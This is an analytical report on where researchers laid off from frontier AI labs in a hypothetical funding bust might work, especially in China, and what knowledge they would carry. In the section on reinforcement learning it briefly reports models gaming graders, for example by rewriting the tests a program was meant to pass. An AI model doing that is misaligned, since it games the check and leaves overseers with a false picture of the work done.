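# Where laid-off frontier AI researchers would go, and what knowledge would go with them

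## The researchers, their employers and the AI market at the end of 2026

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train AI models whose performance is at or near the best available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western ones. Training at that level costs billions of dollars a year. Much of that money comes from investors, who began to doubt in the autumn of 2026 that they would get it back. If private funding fell far enough to make frontier labs cut research staff, which this report calls an investment bust, some of the people who know how to build these systems would be looking for work. Chinese companies, governments, universities and others could then try to hire them, and those that succeeded would gain some of their knowledge.

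The case is hypothetical, and nearly all the moves on record took place in a boom, when employers were bidding for people who already had good jobs. A displaced researcher (a research scientist or engineer who loses a frontier-lab job through cuts, closure or sale) has less bargaining power and may end up somewhere a recruited researcher would not have considered.

### What the researchers do

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes trillions of words of text and code, and after each batch the training program adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next fragment of text a little better. Pretraining researchers choose the data, the design of the network and the pace of the adjustments. A full-sized run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so researchers can't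 try every option at full size. Instead, they train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate, and a good deal of their skill is in knowing when the extrapolation will be wrong.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers write the tasks and graders, and they spend a lot of time dealing with models that score well without doing the work, for instance by rewriting the tests a program was supposed to pass. Infrastructure engineers keep both stages running. They divide one model across thousands of chips, resume the run when chips fail, and write the low-level code that determines how much of the hardware sits idle.

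Evaluation researchers measure what a model can do, including harmful things like helping with a cyberattack. Alignment researchers try to make models act as people intend. Some study a model's internal workings, while others design training to discourage deception or build monitors that flag bad behaviour.

Job titles divide these researchers more sharply than their work does. An alignment researcher who trains a model to be honest uses much the same reinforcement-learning tools as a colleague who trains it to write better code, and an evaluator who can get the best performance from a model has a skill that any developer would pay for.

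### How many there are

The firmest figures are for Anthropic, which disclosed its finances ahead of its stock-market listing in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. OpenAI is still private, and Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Technical staff made up 56% of the company, down from 61% a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026). That is roughly 3,000 people, an upper limit on the number of researchers because technical staff also include engineers who build products and internal tools.

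Job advertisements give a rough lower bound on the number of researchers. Epoch AI's *Go-to-market is the top hiring category at OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that research accounted for 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. If research made up the same share of Anthropic's staff, the company would have about 640 researchers. The true number is probably higher, because Anthropic has only recently shifted its hiring towards sales. Five labs of its size would then employ somewhere between 3,000 and 15,000 researchers. This range is extrapolated, and it is wide because outsiders know little about how many researchers the labs employ.

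Most of these people are new to their employer. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, according to International Business Times UK, so more than three-fifths of its staff must have joined in that time. That is consistent with the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), that median tenure is about nine months. A typical person laid off from Anthropic today would therefore know less than a year of the company's history of experiments, though perhaps several years of a rival's.

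The researchers are also less junior than they were. The junior share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21% to 14% after early 2025, and the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026). Software caused this more than money did. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio in the research departments was 19 to one, according to Financial Express. Technical hiring still grew in absolute terms, but a lab that has learned to do more research with fewer juniors has less reason to rehire them after a downturn. The people it laid off in a deep cut would also be more experienced, on average, than those it employed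 two years ago.

### The market in early December

AI-related shares began to fall soon after 6 October, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record. The worst day was 5 November, after midterm elections in which Democrats gained and voters backed limits on data centres. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% that day (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected for 2028 at risk (The Korea Times, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026).

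Anthropic went public on 19 November. It priced its shares at $83, above its target range, and they closed that day at $97.17. The offering and an accompanying private placement raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Six days later the shares touched $73.85. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributed much of the selling to worry about debt. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing capacity, had risen to almost 18%, a sign that lenders saw a serious chance of default.

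Prices then rebounded. On 1 December Anthropic's shares stood at $110.76, about 50% above their low, while Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, was still about 34% below its October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). The S&P 500 was still up about 8% for the year. Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history during this sharp repricing, so for Anthropic at least it was not an investment bust.

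Anthropic's accounts are also stronger than headlines about AI losses suggest. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, when its operating loss was $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion. Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The charge arose because the notes gained value when Anthropic did, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

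OpenAI's finances are harder to judge. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), citing Reuters' sources, reports that OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would hit $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI was seeking investment at the time, so the projection deserves less weight than the current figure. The company's losses deepened in the second quarter, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, and it has put off its listing until at least 2027. When shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 14% overnight in late November, CNA interpreted the drop as a sign that OpenAI might find it harder to raise money. A bust would probably hurt OpenAI before Anthropic.

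### How a funding shortfall becomes a layoff

The usual account is that a lab short of money cuts payroll because it cannot get out of contracts for computing power signed years ahead. Anthropic's commitments support the part about contracts. It has $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, about half of it due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). That half comes to roughly $100 billion a year, compared with annualised third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. Many portions of the agreements are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, Daily Sabah reports. One exception is a contract with SpaceX worth $1.25 billion a month, which either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital (2026).

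Payroll is much easier to shrink, since American employers can end most jobs at short notice, but the saving would be small compared with spending on compute. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's personnel cost $1.711 billion in the third quarter, nearly two-thirds of it in shares. The cash part was therefore around $600 million, while computing and infrastructure cost about $5 billion, so dismissing every employee would have covered about an eighth of the compute bill.

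So wages alone would be a poor reason to lay off researchers. A better reason is that their experiments use chips whose capacity the lab could sell to customers. A lab that is short of cash and locked into its contracts has a strong motive to move that capacity from research to sales. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reported that Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, valued at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly personnel expenses (excluding shares) in April. List prices overstate what the usage costs Anthropic, but it is clear enough that the usage is growing relative to personnel expenses. If this is right, the first teams to go would be those whose work needs many chips and benefits only a later model, such as pretraining, while the engineers who keep the current model running for customers would be fairly safe. Alignment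 and evaluation teams could be cut or kept, because they bring in little revenue but customers and regulators notice when they disappear.

How soon any of this would happen depends on a lab's reserves. According to Mint, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Together with the proceeds of the listing, that would cover about two years of its average commitments even if revenue stopped. A lab without such reserves would face the choice much sooner.

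A fall in share prices affects staff more quickly, and without dismissals. When shares make up most of a person's pay, halving the share price is a large pay cut unless the employer grants twice as many shares. Early employees would barely notice, because the average exercise price of Anthropic's outstanding options (what the holder pays for a share) is $2.89, so even at the November low the average option was worth about $71. People who joined in 2026 received awards set at a far higher valuation, so they have much less financial reason to stay.

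Wealth also affects where people go next. The data firm Hill.com estimated that, at the listing price, about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in shares and 2,800 held more than $10 million. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong reported the estimate in *Mỹ*, citing CNN. The prospectus does not give individual holdings, so the estimate is uncertain, and staff cannot yet sell most of their shares. But someone with $10 million in shares would still have $1 million after a 90% crash. Many displaced researchers could wait for a job they liked, take a university salary, or stop working.

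### Layoffs, closures, purchases and resignations

How people leave a lab affects where they go. In a layoff, the lab survives and its managers choose whom to cut. They tend to keep the people they would least like a competitor to hire, and the rest leave individually, some facing a visa deadline. Layoffs can also happen without a bust. Meta and Amazon both cut staff while spending on AI was still rising.

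When a lab closes, everyone loses their job at once, including the people the lab would have tried hard to keep if it had survived. Whole teams can then move together, which matters if their knowledge is spread across the members.

When a larger firm buys a struggling lab or hires its team, most of the researchers change employer without looking for a job. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had struggled with the cost of competing at the frontier. As long as Microsoft, Alphabet or Amazon has money to spend, such deals would keep many of a failed American lab's researchers in the country.

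People who resign choose when to leave, usually with an offer in hand, and most of the available data describe them. SignalFire, a venture-capital firm, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). It also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, against 67% at OpenAI. Those figures describe people moving from one rich employer to another, so they are a weak guide to what happens when several labs are cutting staff at once.

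### Where they could go, and what they would take

The nearest destination for laid-off researchers is other American firms, including surviving labs and the banks and software companies that want AI specialists. Western governments worry most about moves to Chinese companies. Studies of those moves usually count Chinese-origin researchers, meaning people whose undergraduate degree is from a Chinese university, whatever their citizenship. A returnee is a researcher who studied or worked abroad and then took a post in their country of origin. A returnee programme is a government scheme that offers researchers abroad money, posts or status to return.

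Governments can hire researchers directly or through state-backed developers, which they own, direct or mainly fund. Universities offer freedom but modest pay. Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters for others to download and run, so what a new hire contributes to a model can spread well beyond the employer. These categories overlap. DeepSeek, for example, is both a Chinese company and an open-weight developer. Some researchers would leave AI altogether.

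A new employer gains only the knowledge it can use. The ability to use outside knowledge, which economists call absorptive capacity, depends here on colleagues, organisation and above all computing power. A department with fifty chips has limited use for an expert in training models on tens of thousands.

Researchers bring roughly two kinds of knowledge. Capability knowledge, such as training recipes and the memory of which experiments failed, makes models more capable, while safety knowledge is used to test, align, secure and monitor them. Much of both is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and which papers and documents do not fully convey. For example, a pretraining researcher may be able to tell from a run's error curve that it will fail next week, but might struggle to write down how.

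## Four views of what a wave of layoffs would do

Forecasts of an AI crash usually don't cover what happens after the layoffs. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) predicts that American AI companies would shrink, dismiss highly skilled employees and turn to defence contracts, while Chinese developers would win customers in poorer countries with cheaper models. It does not discuss where the dismissed employees would work next. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) is mostly about what would happen to investors, unused chips and power lines.

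People who write about where researchers go are nearly always discussing ordinary career moves. Their arguments support four different expectations about layoffs: rivals would gain people they could not hire before (dispersal), other Western employers would hire nearly everyone (absorption), people who moved would carry little knowledge with them (limited portability), and their movement would spread good practice (circulation). With one partial exception, applying these arguments to a bust is an inference.

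### Dispersal

Foreign researchers stay in the West for the pay, the chance to work on the best models, and a visa that often depends on the job. A layoff ends the pay and the work and puts the visa at risk. Chinese employers can now offer frontier work at competitive salaries, so some researchers who would have ignored a recruiter in 2025 would respond to one. Rivals would not need to hire many of them, because a few people who know how a leading lab trains its models could save a competitor months of failed experiments.

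Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, accepts several of these premises. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports his view that some pressures push researchers out of the US while others draw them to China, where companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have built a strong industry and pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley's. The journalist Zijing Wu, in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars*, emphasises the attractions more. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, could have stayed in America after his doctorate but wanted to start a company, and other founders told Wu that their networks and a deeper pool of engineers made this easier in China. A commentary from the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford, calls the return of DeepSeek's American-trained researchers to China a "reverse flow of innovation capacity".

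None of these sources is about layoffs, though Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* touches on them. It reports that when Meta announced in April that it would cut 10% of its staff, a Beijing headhunter named Allen Sun quickly booked a trip to Menlo Park, where Meta has its headquarters. Some of Sun's clients let him promise salaries equal to or above what his targets earn in Silicon Valley. The trip is evidence that Chinese employers want these people, but not that they would go. Mint adds that American companies still generally pay much more, so Chinese firms probably match American pay only for people they particularly want. A bust would narrow the gap by lowering American pay, if *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, is right that AI developers' salaries would probably fall.

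All of this assumes that Chinese employers would still be hiring. In 2025, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that China was "structurally less exposed" to an AI bubble, because its policy favours using AI in factories and public services over building frontier models for their own sake. But by late October 2026 the STAR50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, had fallen 40% in less than four months, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bubble 'Bursting' in China's Stock Market*. The Week's *Why China’s AI bubble is bursting* links some of the doubt about Chinese AI to open-weight models, which have driven such intense price competition that developers may not earn enough to pay for better models.

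A share index is a poor measure of which companies have research budgets, and this one excludes Tencent and Alibaba. But a recruiter quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining. The same article puts top pay for specialists at 20 million yuan a year, or about $2.8 million. Chinese demand could therefore be strong for well-known researchers and weak for everyone else.

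Chinese labs may also need outsiders less than the dispersal view implies. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan argued that copying from American models cannot fully explain Chinese progress, and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations of their own. A lab that innovates has less to learn from a newcomer but can make better use of what the newcomer knows, so Chan's point doesn't clearly favour either side.

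Finally, losing a visa pushes people out of the United States, but not towards China in particular. A French or Indian researcher has no special reason to choose Beijing, and a Chinese one might prefer Singapore, London or Toronto.

### Absorption

If layoffs did not change where researchers wanted to live, most would look for another job nearby. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the best reason to think they would want to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found that of 100 leading Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, despite visa delays, espionage prosecutions and the rise of serious Chinese competitors. Sheehan called this "honestly quite surprising" in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

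On the absorption view, jobs would also be available, because several large American employers do not depend on AI investors for funding. A post on the forum LessWrong, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, points out that Google and Microsoft can fund AI from other, very profitable businesses for as long as shareholders believe in AI. These companies would also know whom they wanted. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes how the leading labs already hire from the same small pool of researchers. And someone with a house and children at an American school would probably accept a large pay cut before moving to another continent. Together, these premises imply that nearly everyone would find work in the West, and that rivals would gain a handful of people they might have hired anyway.

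Sheehan and Zhuang do not make that prediction. They recorded where people worked, but not why they had moved or whether they had lost a job, and the six years they studied included the most generous hiring the field has had. They also warn that the few researchers who went to Chinese institutions tended to be unusually influential, and that the US seems to be attracting fewer new researchers from China. A bust could add to this second problem and help Chinese labs even if nobody left America, because a student in Beijing who reads about layoffs at OpenAI may never apply to an American university.

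A bigger problem with assuming that someone else will be hiring is that in a general bust, a failed lab's competitors are cutting staff too, whereas in a healthy market they can hire the people it lays off. S&P Global (2025) modelled a crash in which overindebted technology companies default, the sector lays off many people and more than 2.5 million American jobs disappear across the economy. Shareholders who accept Google's AI spending today might not accept it after such a crash.

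Defence work could replace some of the lost jobs, since Chatham House expects AI companies to turn to the Pentagon when consumer revenue falls short. But American security clearances normally require citizenship, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers this argument is about. New start-ups would probably not replace many of the lost frontier jobs. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a glut of cheap three-year-old chips would not let newcomers challenge the large firms, which can afford current ones.

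The absorption view can hold even if frontier jobs are scarce, though, because it only requires that laid-off researchers find jobs in the West. A pretraining researcher who ends up improving a bank's fraud detection counts as absorbed. The Western frontier labs still lose that researcher, even though China gains nothing.

### Limited portability

Even if a hundred laid-off researchers joined Chinese labs, those labs might gain much less than you would expect from that number. A frontier model is the work of hundreds of people who share code, records of past experiments and a very large computing cluster. Each understands part of the process and relies on colleagues for the rest. A layoff separates these people and cuts off their access to the code and records. What they remember is suited to their old employer's systems and goes out of date as methods change.

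This view draws heavily on the sociology of tacit knowledge. Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s and concluded that written instructions were not enough without contact with people who had made one work. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on this kind of know-how that humanity could partly lose the ability to design them if no new designers learned the craft. Neither study was about AI companies, so applying their findings to laid-off AI researchers is an inference. Axios comes closer to the subject, remarking that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-lasting teams.

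The sociology supports only half of the argument, however. If papers and manuals cannot convey the knowledge, it spreads mainly through people, which makes hiring them *more* valuable. The limited portability view also needs the knowledge to belong to the team and be of little use to a member who leaves. That is plausible for an engineer who kept 20,000 chips running with custom tools and a dozen colleagues, but much less so for a researcher who remembers that a promising idea failed, since anyone can pass that on in a sentence.

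Employers act as though individuals carry valuable knowledge. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from people it was considering hiring. A court may reject the allegation, but Apple evidently believes that what job candidates remember is worth protecting.

A rival can also hire several people from the same team. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed unit, which builds its foundation models, over the past year, and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. An employer that hires that many people from one unit may also gain some of the team's shared knowledge. Hiring a group this way would be far harder across the Pacific than within China, and it would be easiest after a lab closed.

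Moonshot shows how hard it is to settle the matter with one case. Yang brought an American research training home and, within three years of starting the company, had a 300-person team that produced Kimi K3, which commentators rank alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagship models, according to Wu. Someone who believes in dispersal can point to the great difference one returnee made, while a sceptic can answer that he needed 300 other people and that much of what he had learned at Carnegie Mellon was in published papers.

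### Circulation

The other three views treat movement to a rival as a loss to the West, though sometimes a small one. AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies regional economies at Berkeley, popularised the more hopeful idea of brain circulation. In *The New Argonauts* (2006), she argued that engineers who trained in Silicon Valley and then built companies in places like Taiwan helped both regions, because they kept trading and exchanging ideas with their former colleagues.

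Li Yaqi, who studies US-China AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, applies the same term to the two countries' AI industries in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race*. The relationship between the industries, he says, trained researchers, built companies and "kept each side legible to the other". When people stop moving, the two countries lose what he calls the tacit layer: research instincts, management habits and laboratory culture. Li agrees with the sociologists that this knowledge is hard to write down, but he disagrees with the limited portability view because he thinks people take it with them.

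Applied to a bust, the argument would be that displaced researchers take their working habits to new employers, including the habit of testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A Chinese lab that hired an American lab's evaluator would learn how that testing works. Each country would then have people who understand how the other's labs operate and know whom to call, so it would be less likely to mistake routine research for a breakthrough. The West would gain from a rival's improved safety practice because an accident with a powerful model could harm people in both countries. Neither Saxenian nor Li makes this argument about layoffs, and the part about safety goes well beyond Li's remarks on laboratory culture.

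It also depends on people moving in both directions, and a bust in the West would mainly push people out. Li himself expects that elite researchers and founders may still have the networks and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers will find it harder. Many laid-off researchers would be in the second group.

Returning from China could also be difficult. According to CNA, Chinese authorities reportedly barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI start-up that had relocated from China to Singapore, from leaving China while officials reviewed its deal with Meta. A researcher who moved to China and could not leave might still teach the new lab a good deal, but would do little to improve American understanding of Chinese AI.

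An employer that hires someone for their safety habits acquires their other knowledge too. An alignment researcher's tools also make models more capable, and a person who has protected a lab's model parameters from theft knows where the defences are weak. Movement of researchers between employers is good for safety only if the new employer uses enough of the protective knowledge to outweigh the risk from the rest.

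### The five points in dispute

These views can overlap. Someone might expect nearly all displaced researchers to stay in the West and still worry about ten who leave, or expect many to leave and think it matters little. The disagreements come down to five points:

1. **How many would leave.** The absorption view treats the low departure rate of the boom years as a guide to a bust, while the dispersal view holds that layoffs would change people's choices. Seniority matters here as well as numbers, because a few experienced people could be enough to help a rival.
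2. **What the law permits.** Immigration rules can force a researcher to leave a country, while contracts, secrecy laws and exit controls can restrict where that person goes or what they may use in the next job. Dispersal requires the push to be stronger than the restraints.
3. **Who else can hire.** Absorption needs Western employers with money at a time when frontier labs are cutting, and dispersal needs Chinese employers in the same position. Governments, universities and open-weight developers could alter the outcome for both.
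4. **What capability knowledge travels.** If most of it stays with teams, code and computing clusters, then even a large movement of people would matter less than it seems to. If one person can carry the important parts, a small movement could matter a lot.
5. **What safety knowledge travels.** The circulation view needs researchers to take this knowledge with them, and it needs their new employers to give them the authority, staff and computing power to apply it.

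## How many would move to China

The main studies of AI talent record where authors at NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), one of the leading machine-learning conferences, studied and where they work. They do not track where people go after a layoff. Headhunters provide some further evidence. These sources seem at first to conflict, since one study shows China overtaking the United States, another shows almost nobody leaving America, and the headhunters describe growing numbers of people going home.

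### Where Chinese-origin researchers work

The largest study is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China published in September 2026. The papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of them, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. The career histories came from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the conference's submission website. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), AI coding tools helped process the data and people checked the results.

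In 2025, 41% of the traced authors worked in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022. Chinese-origin researchers made up 57% of the 2025 group. Of these researchers, 69% worked in China, up from 57% in 2022.

The Economist separately analysed a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37% of authors worked at Chinese organisations and 32% at American ones, and that 68% of those with Chinese first degrees were still in China. Ma and Yang relied on authors who kept detailed profiles, but their result closely matches the random sample, which suggests that missing profiles did not distort it much. Both analyses cover only one conference.

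Of the Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS 2019, 37% were at Chinese institutions, according to Sheehan and Zhuang, so the share has nearly doubled in six years. Much of that increase comes from graduates who never left China rather than from researchers leaving America. InfoCom reports that only 20% of Tsinghua University's engineers applied to American institutions in 2026, compared with 50% before 2020.

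The number of Chinese-origin authors working abroad has grown. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports 1,460 Chinese-origin authors among the 3,153 traced in 2022, and 5,903 among the 10,280 traced in 2025. About 43% of the Chinese-origin authors in 2022 and 31% in 2025 worked outside China. Scaled up to all the authors at each conference, that is roughly 1,900 people in 2022 and 4,600 in 2025. New arrivals could be masking some departures.

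### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

Carnegie China also published a 30 to 1 ratio for the flow of talent between the two countries, which news reports have widely repeated. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) summarised it as 30 Chinese researchers in the US for every one in China who "made the opposite journey". A reader could easily take this to mean that 30 Chinese researchers moved to America last year for every one who went home.

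The ratio compares the number of people with a Chinese first degree who work in the United States with the number with an American first degree who work in China. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* points out that the data do not show when anyone moved, so they partly reflect decisions people made before the recent American restrictions on visas and research funding.

Most returnees do not appear in the ratio. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has an American doctorate, but because his first degree is from Tsinghua, this method counts him as a Chinese-origin researcher working in China, just like a colleague who has never lived abroad. Also, the one person in China for every 30 in America may well be a Chinese citizen who went to college in California and then returned.

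The same problem affects the net figures. Ma and Yang report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives China's unrounded share of the workforce as 40.6%, or 4,174 of the 10,280 authors. Subtracting the 5,903 authors with Chinese first degrees gives −1,729. China's loss is therefore the gap between the number of these authors it educated and the number it now employs. If a thousand of those abroad had returned in 2025, China would still have shown a net loss, though a smaller one.

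### How many have gone back

Counting how many researchers return to China requires looking up the same people twice, as Sheehan and Zhuang did. They started from a 2020 Paulson Institute study, which picked 175 papers at random from those accepted at NeurIPS 2019 and researched their 675 authors. Of these, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and worked or studied at a US institution. In 2025, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions elsewhere.

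They classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so some of the 87 could be living in China. Microsoft, for instance, has long had a research laboratory in Beijing. He Kaiming and his colleagues produced ResNet there, a neural network design that Nature ranks as the most cited research of this century, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). The employer's nationality probably affects who gains a researcher's knowledge more than the researcher's address does.

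Of the 87 who stayed with US institutions, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. Of the ten who left for Chinese institutions, five became professors at leading universities, two founded start-ups, and two took senior positions at large technology companies. So in six years of worsening relations between the two countries, only about four in 100 took leading roles in Chinese industry, though Yang was one of them.

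Ten departures in 100 over six years is about 1.7% a year. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.8% to 3.2% a year.

In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that three headhunters had moved more than 30 researchers from the United States to China in twelve months. InfoCom gives the same total and adds that it had been in single figures the year before. The total includes Wu Yonghui, who went from Google DeepMind to ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who went from OpenAI to Tencent. Headhunters have a commercial interest in describing a busy market, and some of the increase may reflect growth in their own business. But their count leaves out people who find a job through a former classmate.

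Thirty people a year is also less surprising given how many could go. Of the authors Ma and Yang traced, about 3,500 work in the United States, and The Economist found that roughly 35% of authors at American institutions have a Chinese first degree. Scaled up to the whole conference, that gives about 3,000 people in the United States with Chinese first degrees. If they left at the follow-up's rate of 1.7%, around 50 would go to China in an ordinary year. The headhunters' total is compatible with that rate, although the senior researchers they target may now be leaving faster than the rest.

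The sources are therefore mostly consistent. China's share has risen mainly because more of its graduates stay there, while people already established in America have seldom gone back. Those who do return are often senior enough to make the news. The Business Times' *归国者* notes that returnees are still few but many become executives, chief scientists or professors. One of its examples is Zhou Hao, who was responsible for reinforcement learning on Google's Gemini models and joined Alibaba in January.

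The Economist's figures seem to show a higher rate of return. By 2025, 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had gone back to China, up from 12% in 2019. But this group includes people who studied in Europe or Singapore, and people who went home as soon as they graduated. New graduates don't have to quit a job to move, as a researcher at OpenAI would. The increase could still mean that recent graduates feel less attached to the West than the 2019 group did, and a layoff would put lab employees in much the same position as new graduates.

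### An estimate for 3,000 displaced researchers

Suppose frontier labs laid off 3,000 researchers, the low end of the range given earlier for the total at five labs. If 35% of them were of Chinese origin, the share The Economist found among conference authors at American institutions, that would be 1,050 people.

If they moved to Chinese employers at the follow-up's rate of 1.7% a year, 18 would go in the first year. That number would be 105 if the layoffs raised the rate to 10%, and 315 if they raised it to 30%. The table also shows results for Chinese-origin shares of 15% and 50%.

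| Chinese-origin share of the 3,000 | Chinese-origin researchers | 1.7% move | 10% move | 30% move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 450 | 8 | 45 | 135 |
| 35% | 1,050 | 18 | 105 | 315 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 26 | 150 | 450 |

Only the 1.7% rate comes from observed moves. The 10% and 30% rates are assumptions. At 10%, layoffs would send as large a share to China in one year as left in six years of the boom, which seems plausible in a deep bust. A 30% rate would slightly exceed the share of foreign-trained Chinese authors who are now back in China, and that share took years to build up. To reach 30%, Chinese companies would probably have to hire many ordinary engineers as well as the well-known researchers they pursue now.

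The rate at which laid-off researchers would move to China is unknown because Sheehan and Zhuang observed people who were mostly free to stay where they were. A laid-off researcher would compare a job in Beijing with whatever else is on offer, rather than with a good job they already have at Google. If their visa depends on employment, they may also have little time to decide.

Surveys of intentions are inconclusive too. According to Mint, about four in five of the 6,700 Chinese nationals who received American research doctorates in the year to June 2024 intended to stay in America. Mint also cites a 2025 LinkedIn survey in which 59% of more than 1,000 Chinese doctoral students overseas planned to return to China, up from 38% the year before. The first figure deserves more weight because it comes from an official census of people completing doctorates at American institutions, while the LinkedIn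 survey was much smaller and not confined to America. But the census is older, and opinion may have changed since.

Age could also matter. The *China AI Atlas*, an online database that groups researchers by the year they probably finished their doctorates, suggests that people tend to return to China some years after studying abroad. Many of the younger ones are still in postdoctoral posts or early industry jobs and have not yet had to decide. A layoff could make them decide sooner. In that case, some of the people who moved to China in the first year would have gone later anyway, and the bust would have caused fewer additional moves than the first-year total.

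### Conference authors and lab employees

The 35% is uncertain too, because people who publish at NeurIPS are not typical of people who work at frontier labs. Ma and Yang's sample has too many academics relative to people from industry, according to Hindustan Times. The Economist says that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion and that China's open-source culture may encourage publication, while much of America's best talent works in labs that keep their research secret. A pretraining researcher who has published nothing since joining OpenAI may be exactly who a rival wants to hire, but would not appear in either study of the 2025 conference.

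The few available figures for the labs themselves vary widely. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. The list included people in marketing, design and management, so the share among researchers alone may be higher. According to a leaked list, half of the first researchers in Meta's superintelligence lab were from China. Meta had just assembled that group by recruiting stars, so the group is unlikely to be typical of the industry.

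The definition of a Chinese-origin researcher excludes Chinese citizens who went to college in America, some of whom would be as willing to return as a Tsinghua graduate, and includes people who became American citizens long ago. These errors partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much.

The rate at which researchers return to China affects the estimate more than any of this. Raising the Chinese-origin share from 15% to 50% roughly triples the number who leave, while raising the annual return rate from 1.7% to 30% multiplies it by more than 17.

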